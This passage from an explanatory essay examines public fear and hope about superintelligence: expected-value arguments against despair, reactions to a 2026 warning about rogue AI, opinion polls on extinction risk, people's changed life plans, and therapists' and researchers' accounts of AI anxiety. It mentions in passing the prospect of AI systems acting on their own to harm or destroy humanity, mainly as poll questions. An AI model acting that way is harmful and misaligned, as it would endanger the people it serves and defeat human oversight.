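| Carla | 90% | 90% | None |
| Dina | 90% | 90.01% | 0.01 percentage points |

Ana and Beth are equally pessimistic, but only Beth has a reason to try. Dina is as optimistic as Carla and has as much reason to try as Beth. With about eight billion people alive, raising the odds of survival by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation. So Beth's low estimate doesn't justify giving up, and Carla could reasonably do nothing despite excellent odds.

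Almost nobody can expect to make as large a difference as Beth. If one person's efforts raise the chance of survival by one in a billion, they still save eight lives in expectation, which sounds like enough to justify a career. But nobody can estimate such a small effect, and the person might just as easily do harm, perhaps by discrediting the cause or helping a reckless company look responsible. Many philosophers also doubt that people should follow expected value when the probabilities are this tiny, because a large enough promised benefit would then outweigh every ordinary duty. The calculation shows that bad odds alone don't make trying pointless, but not that a particular person's work is worthwhile.

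Yudkowsky's 2022 estimate is also an odd reason to stop trying. He thought humanity would die partly because researchers, managers and governments would not try very hard. A minister who reads his estimate and concludes that seeking a treaty is pointless treats her own inaction as settled, when she is still deciding whether to act. If enough people in her position reason the same way, their belief in the forecast will make it come true.

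These estimates also change. Soares reportedly gave humanity a 5% chance in 2014. He raised it to more than 10% after a conference at which influential people seemed to understand the danger, then lowered it again when he decided that they understood it less well than he had thought. Someone who had given up for good at 5% could not have used the opportunities that seemed to open later. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nobody would listen, but the next year he thought that ordinary people might be more willing to listen than the experts he had been talking to. It is still unknown whether they will listen in time, but he could only find out by continuing to talk.

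A person with a grim estimate need not feel cheerful. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* treats what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel as separate questions. Sorrow seems a fitting response to the belief that everyone you love will probably die, and Yudkowsky thought it beneath his dignity to pretend he felt none. But it would be a mistake to take that sorrow as proof that nothing will help.

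Stopping can still be reasonable for a particular person. She may be exhausted, or have tried everything she is good at, or have other people who need her more. A nurse with two small children and no way into research or politics might decide to sign a petition and spend her evenings with her family. Her reasons would be much the same if she thought humanity's chances were excellent.

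## How widely does the public share the dread and the hope?

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned in the Wall Street Journal that rogue AI systems could destroy civilization. Until then, people had argued about this danger mostly on the internet and in Silicon Valley. By the end of the week, the debate had spread to Bible study groups, family dinners and late-night television, and pollsters soon began asking about it nationwide.

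### The week of Coxon's warning

Coxon feared that AI was on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at Anthropic, echoed him and put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Posts by Coxon and a colleague drew hundreds of millions of views. Many Americans were already uneasy about AI after a summer of reading about the attack on Hugging Face, new data centres and AI-enabled surveillance cameras.

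The Journal's reporters described the next few days in a story that Hindustan Times also carried. Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI got more than ten times its usual page views, a record. Nate Soares's publisher told him he had sold more books on Wednesday than he usually sells in a week. Jeffrey Ladish noticed several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000, to Palisade Research, the safety nonprofit he runs mainly on grants. In Miami, the Reverend Christopher Benek got several questions about AI at a Bible study, and one of his worship leaders told him that this felt "next level" because it was everywhere in the press. Two parents approached Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on.

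Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. Opening a Wikipedia article takes a few seconds, and curious people do it as readily as frightened ones. Selling a week's worth of books in a day is about seven times the usual rate, but the story gives no totals, and some buyers may have been sceptics. A $40,000 gift suggests conviction, but only in one donor.

Much of the new anxiety was also about dangers short of extinction. Erez Kaminski, whose company sells compliance software to medical device makers, said about half his customers raised worries about AI in calls that week. The dangers in his business are an injection of the wrong drug or a hacked database. Customers of a cybersecurity company who had assumed nobody would attack them began preparing for a breach. Coxon's warning seems to have made people more alert to the dangers of AI in general, including those he had not mentioned.

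Others were unmoved. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent her friends a link to Coxon's interview on CNN. A few agreed with her, while others thought she was "the weird friend". Sean Byrnes, who coaches the heads of young technology companies, spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event, and none took seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He thought this was because they see AI's mistakes up close. He may be right, but people whose companies depend on AI also have a motive to find the danger far-fetched. A dozen guests at one event also can't represent chief executives in general.

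Allies of the Trump administration suggested that nonprofits had helped orchestrate the alarm, which Coxon denied. Even if the reactions were spontaneous, reporters looking for panic will tend to find people who are panicking. A poll also includes people who never heard of Coxon, or who heard of him and carried on as usual.

### Seven polls in a month

At least seven national polls asked Americans about AI between 13 September and 13 October, and their results on what to do about it are similar. In Politico's poll, as described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans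 Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most people want to slow AI down and very few want to stop it completely.

The results on how many people fear the worst vary much more, mainly because the pollsters asked different questions. The table adds two more polls, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

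| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents said about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | 17% that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% that the risk is significant, 26% that it is moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | 73% worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society |
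| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 80% call it extremely or very important that the United States ensure AI stays under human control |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival |
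| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | 33% see a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI |

### Concerned about survival, but not expecting extinction

Quinnipiac's 73% and ABC's 33% don't necessarily conflict, because the same people could have given both answers. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because that chance of everyone dying is alarming. She could also tell ABC that the risk is not high, because she thinks humanity will probably survive.

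"Concerned" can refer to how likely people think an outcome is or to how bad it would be, and Quinnipiac's question doesn't separate the two. The question is also easy to agree with, because Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which they could do without causing extinction. ABC asked about extinction itself, and its 33% excludes everyone who saw a smaller risk.

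ABC's respondents also rated several more familiar dangers. Some 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. Respondents with these dangers in mind may have used "high" only for things they expected to happen.

The polls look more consistent if one counts only the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% said they were very concerned, which is close to ABC's 33% and to the 37% who told Politico's pollsters that the risk was significant or that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. So perhaps a third of American adults took the danger of extinction very seriously that autumn, and another third somewhat seriously. But the pollsters interviewed different people, so nobody knows whether the people who are very concerned also see a high risk.

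Some of these answers are hard to take literally. If 17% of adults, more than 40 million Americans, believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, one would expect that belief to be more visible. Some respondents were probably expressing strong disapproval of AI, and some people click through online surveys carelessly. Respondents also readily agree that humanity could end in other ways. In 2023, when YouGov asked Americans which of nine threats were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 70% chose nuclear weapons, 62% an act of God and 25% an alien invasion. AI, at 44%, ranked near the bottom.

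Many worried people fear a different danger from the one Coxon or Yudkowsky describes. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

### Who worries, and since when

The polling company YouGov has tracked public dread since April 2023 by asking adults the same question, how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the 20,810 adults asked that April, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). YouGov found that the total had fallen to 43% by November of that year. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a survey in late 2024. Concern then rose again between March and June 2025, according to YouGov.

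Worry about extinction fell while people were getting used to chatbots, then returned, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

Pew Research Center has asked a milder question since 2021. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives these shares for "more concerned than excited", counting independents with the party they lean towards:

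| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023, but Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more concerned party. Pew Research Center found that liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew did not ask people why they had changed their minds, but one plausible reason is that a Republican president began promoting AI.

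Pew did its interviews in June 2026, so Democrats had become the more worried party well before Coxon resigned. In a YouGov poll in March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were already concerned that "a technology" might end the human race.

The party gap also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 17% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and the same share of Donald Trump's said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News found that views did not closely follow party. But in ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats said there was a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. Perhaps the most convinced pessimists come equally from both parties, while people with less settled views are more likely to follow their party.

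Younger people are gloomier about AI in general. In ABC News' poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 or more. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, with attitudes worsening particularly among young adults. YouGov's figures followed a similar pattern. But none of these questions is about extinction, and a student may call AI bad for society because she expects it to take the job she is training for.

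People who know AI well do not seem calmer about it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs reported that in the late 2024 survey, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the average. This counts against the idea that AI frightens people because it is unfamiliar, and it makes the dozen chief executives look unusual. But frequent users may differ from other people in age and politics, and fear may have led some people to learn about AI.

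### Hope beside the fear

Americans hope mostly for practical things from AI. CBS News reported that many people who want to slow AI down also think it can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and gave this as one reason so few want to stop it altogether. The Economist and YouGov polled 1,604 adults in late May 2026, and a majority agreed that AI would unlock new possibilities and alleviate suffering (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*).

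People seem less hopeful when pollsters ask about more ordinary benefits. In ABC's poll, only 34% of respondents saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive and 13% that it would create many new jobs. ABC's published results on benefits don't cover medicine, where hope seems to be strongest.

Few pollsters ask about the transhumanists' larger hopes. The closest figure is from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), in which 65.9% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". They would not necessarily welcome this, since 59.4% in the same survey agreed that using AI this way would cross boundaries that nobody should cross, and 64.4% that it would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not.

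These figures also set a minimum and a maximum for how many people have both hopes and fears. If 65.9% of people agree with one statement and 59.4% with another, the two groups add up to 125.3%, so at least 25.3% must agree with both. The overlap could be as large as 59.4% if everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one.

| Hopeful answer | Fearful answer | Share who gave both |
|---|---|---|
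| AI will let humanity push beyond its limits: 65.9% | AI will cross boundaries that nobody should cross: 59.4% | Between 25.3% and 59.4% |
| AI in science will have valuable unintended outcomes: 51.7% | AI in science will have harmful unintended outcomes: 69.5% | Between 21.2% and 51.7% |
| AI will help to solve problems such as curing cancer: 60% | AI will destroy humanity: 53% | Between 13% and 53% |

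The last row comes from a late 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, reported by Android Central, and counts everyone who called each outcome somewhat or very likely. At least one American in eight therefore thought AI was likely to help cure diseases like cancer and also likely to destroy humanity. These answers can be consistent, because the cures could come first. Someone might also call two outcomes "somewhat likely" without expecting both.

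In Pew's 2026 survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew's question doesn't measure how strong these feelings are, so the 37% may include people whose strong hope and fear alternate, as Hume described, as well as people who rarely think about AI and found the middle answer convenient.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that warns about advanced AI, got a similar result in its survey. Majorities thought the benefits of superhuman AI were good reasons to develop it and the risks were good reasons not to. About half thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The group has an interest in such results, but polls by news organizations show similar views.

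People also tend to be more hopeful for themselves than for everyone else. In ABC's poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, and 42% said it was good for society. Travis M. reports on the website Clearer Thinking that 55% of participants in one study were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. A mother of two from Farmington, Missouri, told the Washington Post that AI tools had helped her through a legal dispute over housing, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. She had also mistaken AI-generated videos for real ones. Though her own experience had been fairly good, she feared what AI might do to the people around her, and she did not want her children to use it in place of contact with other people.

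"Society" includes anyone who would die in an extinction. If people who expect AI to destroy humanity still say AI will be good for them, they presumably imagine the destruction as far away, or don't think about it when they answer questions about their own lives.

### Other countries

Politico's pollsters also surveyed five other countries in mid-September, interviewing 12,407 people in all. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* gives figures of 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. These probably measure support for a pause, since the American figure matches the 48% who wanted one, although the Russian report describes them as the shares of people who see risks in uncontrolled AI development. In Spain, the sixth country, 39.8% wanted development to continue, compared with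 31% in the United States.

Each country's sample was about 2,000 people, so a difference of less than three points could easily be chance. Britain and Germany probably differ a little, but Canada, France and the United States are too close to rank. The similar results suggest that the alarm was not limited to the country where Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* is based on a separate September poll in Britain.

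All six countries are wealthy Western democracies and share much of the same news and many of the same films. The results are weak evidence about people in India, Nigeria or China, who may expect quite different things from AI.

### From an opinion to a feeling

A person can call a risk significant without feeling anything about it, but commentators often treat such polls as measures of emotion. Politico's pollsters asked people to estimate a risk, yet Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* called the results a reminder of the "almost unfathomable depth of negative opinion about AI", from hate to fear.

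A poll from earlier in 2026 suggests that many people do something like this. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of those voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

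The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Each voter could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay her rent may put the cost of living first even if AI frightens her. Others may think extinction is likely but a century away. Someone in existential despair might leave AI off her list because she thinks politicians can't do anything about it. In the week of Coxon's warning, the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel suggested that the subject is too much for people to comprehend. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that very few voters who expected extinction were treating it as a political emergency.

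Some pollsters have asked about feelings directly. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These words express doubt and watchfulness, which can be much milder than dread. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of those who use it daily. The share who were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, a change that questions about risk would not have revealed. People who are angry usually blame someone, so the anger may have more to do with companies and politicians than with fear of AI itself.

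In June, Verasight, another polling company, asked 1,690 adults whether they agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI", and summed up its findings in the title *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026). That statement comes closer to dread, but some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads to them. Their agreement also doesn't show whether the anxiety passes in a minute or keeps them awake every night. Measuring such distress takes clinical questions, which these polls did not include.

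Despair requires both dread and a sense that little can be done. The polls offer some evidence that most Americans don't have that sense, because they support rules for AI, and people rarely support rules they consider pointless. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails.

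They may doubt that anyone will make the rules, though. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a better job of handling AI. About half the respondents in Politico's poll thought that AI executives sincerely believe their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Someone who believes that the danger is real and that rules would help, but that nobody in power will write them, is close to despair. To count such people, pollsters would have to ask whether respondents expect anyone to prevent the disaster, as well as whether someone should.

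### Did the alarm last?

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after Coxon's warning, so a rise in fear in September is hard to detect. The Straits Times reported that the share of Americans who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days ending 20 September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. But if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points.

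Quinnipiac's longer comparison shows no rise in pessimism after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of adults thought in mid-March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. By the end of September, after both events, the figure was 53%.

Coxon's warning may have had a larger effect on fear of extinction than on these broader judgements. It may also have given people who were already pessimistic a reason to talk about it, which would explain why Wikipedia's page views jumped while Quinnipiac's figure did not. ABC News' 33% dates from about five weeks after the warning, by which time the initial shock could have faded. ABC published no earlier figure, so the 33% could be down from a higher peak in September, or roughly the share of Americans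 who had held that view all along.

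## What does the expectation do to people's lives and health?

Some people have left careers, stopped saving for retirement or ended relationships because they expect AI to transform or destroy the world soon. Others live much as they did before but tell their therapists that they can't stop worrying about it. Most of the evidence about both groups comes from interviews with a few people, because researchers have only begun to measure this kind of distress.

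### Changed plans

The journalist Rob Price collected many such decisions for Business Insider in 2025. One person, whom he calls Henry, is a young AI safety researcher near San Francisco who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will threaten all of humanity within a few years. According to Rambler's *Нейросети сотрут нас всех*, a Russian retelling of the report, Henry has given up romantic relationships to focus on preventing this, and he donates a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He also designed a shelter against biological weapons, which he thought would cost $10,000 with three years of food. Later he decided to buy land in California for a sturdier one. By then he expected a hostile superintelligence to win a war, after which it might keep the survivors in a kind of zoo. Henry asked Price not to use his real name because he didn't want people to think of him as a survivalist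 if the worst never happened.

Henry is very pessimistic, but he isn't in despair, since he acts as if his work, money and shelter could all make a difference. Air filters and three years of food might get a family through an engineered epidemic, but they would do little against a superintelligence that was trying to kill everyone and could wait for the food to run out.

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team that they would build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence, as Fortune (2025) recounted from the book *Empire of AI*. He expected AI development to succeed, and thought governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists who made it would need protection. In Stockholm, Ulrik Horn founded a company that sells ready-made shelters for $39,000. *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, a commentary in Holistic News, questions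 the motives of preppers who are also salespeople. They might believe their warnings and also profit from them.

People have also given up jobs and degrees. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), had left both companies by September 2026. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dropped out because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated, as Landymore reports in *AGI In the Sky*. Few forecasts would justify that fear on their own, since even a first-year student usually graduates in four years.

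Two of the people in Price's report connect AI with the end of a relationship. A biomedical researcher left her long-term partner after realizing that, as AI improved, she no longer valued intelligence above everything else in a man. She now cares more about charm, sociability and looks. Holly Elmore, who runs a group that protests against AI development, said a disagreement with her husband about how to reduce the danger from AI had hastened their divorce. She wanted mass protests against companies such as OpenAI, and he thought protests wouldn't work. Each account comes from only one partner, and couples separate for many reasons.

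Aella, a researcher and sex worker who is well known on social media, has responded to her fear of an AI apocalypse by trying to get as much out of life as she can. She organizes wilder orgies, spends her savings, exercises less and has tried hard drugs. She has also frozen her eggs, which would be pointless if she were sure she had only a few years to live.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many of these views may result from groupthink among people in Silicon Valley who live and work together and reinforce one another's gloom. Groupthink would explain why such decisions are common in one small circle, but so would its members' greater knowledge of AI. Price was also looking for striking stories, and a researcher who shared Henry's fears but kept her husband, hobbies and pension would have made a much less interesting one.

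### Opposite expectations, same decision

Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for his forecasts for the AI Futures Project, and Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, have both stopped saving for retirement. According to Rambler, uncertainty about the coming decades makes it seem better to them to spend the money now. Their decision alone doesn't show whether they expect to be dead or rich.

The forum post *Rational retirement plans* argues that people between their twenties and their forties should spend their money now, whether they feel hope or despair about superintelligence. It assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years. If it kills everyone, nobody will be left to spend their savings. If it goes well, a little money will buy so much happiness that having more will hardly matter.

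Another post, *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, suggests as a compromise that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. Someone who would normally save $1,000 a month and puts that chance at 40% would save $400.

This rule treats savings as worthless in every future that AI transforms. But AI might take most jobs without making everyone rich, and then people would depend on whatever they already owned. The invented numbers below show how much this possibility matters. In them, a saved dollar is worth 1 to the woman if she has an ordinary retirement.

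| Future | Probability | Worth of a saved dollar | Probability × worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| AI makes everyone rich | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| An ordinary retirement | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| AI takes the jobs, and people without savings are poor | 10% | 5 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.93** |

With these numbers, a saved dollar is worth almost as much to her as it would be if AI never transformed anything. If she lowers the chance of the last future from 10% to 2% and adds those 8 points to the rich one, the total falls to about 0.54. Her decision therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

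Some people work harder because they expect AI to make human intelligence less valuable. One entrepreneur in Price's report sees the next few years as the last chance to make a fortune before that happens and a class of technological feudal lords takes over. In a summary of a podcast episode, Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that some AI researchers build the technology partly to avoid falling into a "permanent underclass". When a guest on the podcast asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea.

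Saving too little can also do more harm than saving too much. A woman who saves and then dies in a catastrophe has missed some holidays, but if she spends everything and lives to 85, she may be poor for twenty years. A reader who replied to *Rational retirement plans* summarized the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's advice, which was to keep saving because the money will be useful in some futures. The reader saved mainly because it gave life a sense of normalcy.

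### What therapists hear

In September and October 2026, several American therapists told reporters that more clients were bringing up AI. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that AI had become a regular part of her workday and that she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Even her clients outside the technology industry talked about it, according to *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026). Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, called the anxiety "techistential dread" and described it as a kind of vertigo in which people wonder whether each advance will help them or threaten human thriving.

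Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple in Minnesota who both treat anxiety, had also noticed an increase. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), they connect predictions of human extinction with anticipatory anxiety, or worry about something that hasn't happened yet. Justin Matthews said that people with catastrophic thoughts can lose touch with what matters to them and stop being present with friends and family. For example, a father might spend his daughter's birthday dinner wondering whether she will live to be twenty.

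But when Justin Matthews explained why people were anxious, he mentioned uncertainty about jobs. Therapists had described much the same fear months before Coxon's warning. In January, Harvey Lieberman, a clinical psychologist in New York, told CNBC that he most often heard the fear of becoming useless, according to Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*. Emma Kobil, a counsellor in Denver, had clients who were grieving for jobs they had already lost to AI. They could be in great distress without ever thinking about extinction.

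None of the therapists gave figures, and their clients had chosen to seek help. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. The figure comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, and doesn't show how severe the anxiety is.

### What researchers have measured

In a psychiatric study, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that AI made 96% of participants anxious about death, 93% about condemnation and 92.7% about meaninglessness. They surveyed 300 adults with no history of mental illness, using an English questionnaire distributed through social media in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. Participants answered yes or no to the 13 statements of an existing scale, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". The researchers had added the words "In terms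 of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement.

There are several reasons to doubt their percentages:

- A woman who has always feared death could have agreed with the statement about death whatever she thought of AI. The researchers had no second group that answered without the added words, so they couldn't tell how much of the anxiety AI had caused.
- Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were not aware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT.
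- The researchers seem to have counted people as anxious about a topic if they gave even one anxious answer about it. For emptiness, 157 people gave an anxious answer to one statement and 171 to the other, and the researchers reported 237 people, or 79%. If they counted this way, only 91 people, or 30%, gave anxious answers to both.
- More than four in five participants said no to "I know life has meaning". It seems more likely that the added words or the English confused many of them than that so many people with no history of mental illness doubted this.
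- The text and the tables disagree. According to the text, 123 participants used AI every day in their careers, but the table gives only two.

None of the 13 statements covers human extinction or whether the anxiety keeps people from sleeping or working. The study is therefore very weak evidence about how many people suffer from dread of superintelligence.

Researchers could do better by asking about extinction separately. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review of the psychiatric literature, distinguishes five kinds of anxiety about AI. People may fear that they can't keep up with it, that it will take their jobs, that it will watch them or make decisions about them that nobody can explain, that it will blur the line between humans and machines, or that it will threaten human survival. One kind can contribute to another. For example, someone who distrusts the software that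 rejected her job application may start to worry about human survival too. Jo traces the separate category for existential risk to a list of eight kinds of AI anxiety that Li and Huang proposed in 2020.

The questionnaire that Jo presents as representative is less useful for studying fear of extinction. Its four parts cover learning to use AI, losing work to it, depending on it too much, and finding humanlike AI frightening. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports an average score of 69.6, on a scale from 21 to 147, among 3,270 adults who took a German version in January 2025. That is about 3.3 out of 7 per question, slightly below the midpoint. Women, older people and retired people had the highest averages. Retired people have no jobs to lose, so job loss can't be the only source of this anxiety. But the paper defines AI anxiety as fear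 about changes in a person's own life, so the averages don't show how many people fear for humanity.

Some research that links AI to depression is about the stress of using AI rather than expectations about superintelligence. Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which those with more of this stress also had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. The stress accounted for about 12% of the differences between people in anxiety and just under 10% in depression. An office worker who struggles with a new program every month could score high for this kind of stress even if she never thinks about superintelligence. She might also find the program more stressful because she is already depressed.

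Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. About 12% of the posts they classified were mainly about existential risk, alignment or AI systems acting on their own, and about 15% were about addiction, dependency and chatbots that displaced human relationships. Someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot needs different help from someone who can't stop thinking about extinction, though both may write that AI is ruining their lives. The two forums attract people with these problems, so the percentages don't show how common either problem is elsewhere.

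### Worry with and without impairment

Climate change is the closest comparison, because it is also a danger that scientists take seriously and no single person can stop. The consultant Bindu Sivasankaran Nair writes in Hindustan Times that surveys have found effects of climate anxiety on sleep, concentration and relationships. In *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (2022), Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed people in 32 countries and found that those with more climate anxiety had lower well-being in almost all of them. In most countries, they also did more for the environment. The survey can't show whether the anxiety or the action came first, since people who campaign also read more bad news.

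The same person can be both active and unwell. Henry does research, gives money away and has built his life around preventing a catastrophe, but he has also given up on finding a partner. His friends could reasonably admire his dedication or worry about him.

Worry about superintelligence may be harder to act on than worry about climate change. Someone worried about the climate can insulate her house, fly less and join a local campaign, even if each makes only a tiny difference. Someone outside the AI industry has fewer options, and cancelling a chatbot subscription is unlikely to feel meaningful. If action protects people from helplessness, which the climate survey doesn't establish, fear of AI might do more harm than equally strong fear of climate change.

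Jo treats AI anxiety as a stress response that can worsen existing problems, not as a diagnosis. Clinicians should find out whether a patient is sleeping badly, falling behind at work, withdrawing from people or thinking about suicide. They should also judge whether the fear is out of proportion to the real threat, which is much harder for superintelligence than for spiders because experts disagree about how large the threat is. A therapist can still recognize and treat a client's insomnia without deciding who is right about AI.

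### Advice for worried people

Much of the advice from therapists is about following the news. Jo recommends choosing a few reliable sources and limiting the time spent on them. Jo also advises against searching before bed or when very anxious, because people looking for reassurance often find something more frightening. The Minnesota therapists likewise warn against reading about AI out of fear. This is sensible advice for most people, but AI safety researchers have to read about AI for their jobs.

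Jenny Matthews suggests that people focus on what they can control until there is more "concrete, undeniable information". That may relieve a student who can do nothing about AI this week, but it would be bad advice for a government minister, since undeniable evidence of a dangerous superintelligence might come too late to act on. For tightness in the chest or trouble breathing, Matthews recommends that people name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. This directs attention to the present and doesn't require them to change their minds about AI.

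Cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment for anxiety and depression, teaches patients to notice a frightening thought, look at the evidence for it and consider alternatives. In Jo's example, a patient who thinks AI will completely replace her at work learns to think that it may take over some tasks while her judgement and relationships still matter. The new thought is also a forecast and may be wrong.

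The therapist has even less evidence to work with when a client fears extinction. If the client is certain that everyone will be dead by 2030, the therapist can point out that few forecasters are that sure. But if the client puts the chance at 10%, some researchers at leading AI companies would put it higher, and the therapist has no better estimate to offer. The therapist can still question the belief that such a risk makes it pointless to study, or that reading about it late into the night makes anyone safer.

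Some of Jo's other suggestions suit fears about using AI better than fears about its future. An anxious patient might try AI on small tasks, such as summarizing a document, and find that it goes better than she expected, but a good summary is no evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Jo also recommends learning more about AI and coming to see it as a tool that people can understand and manage. People who fear superintelligence doubt that humans could manage it, and in YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI were more worried about extinction than people who never used it.

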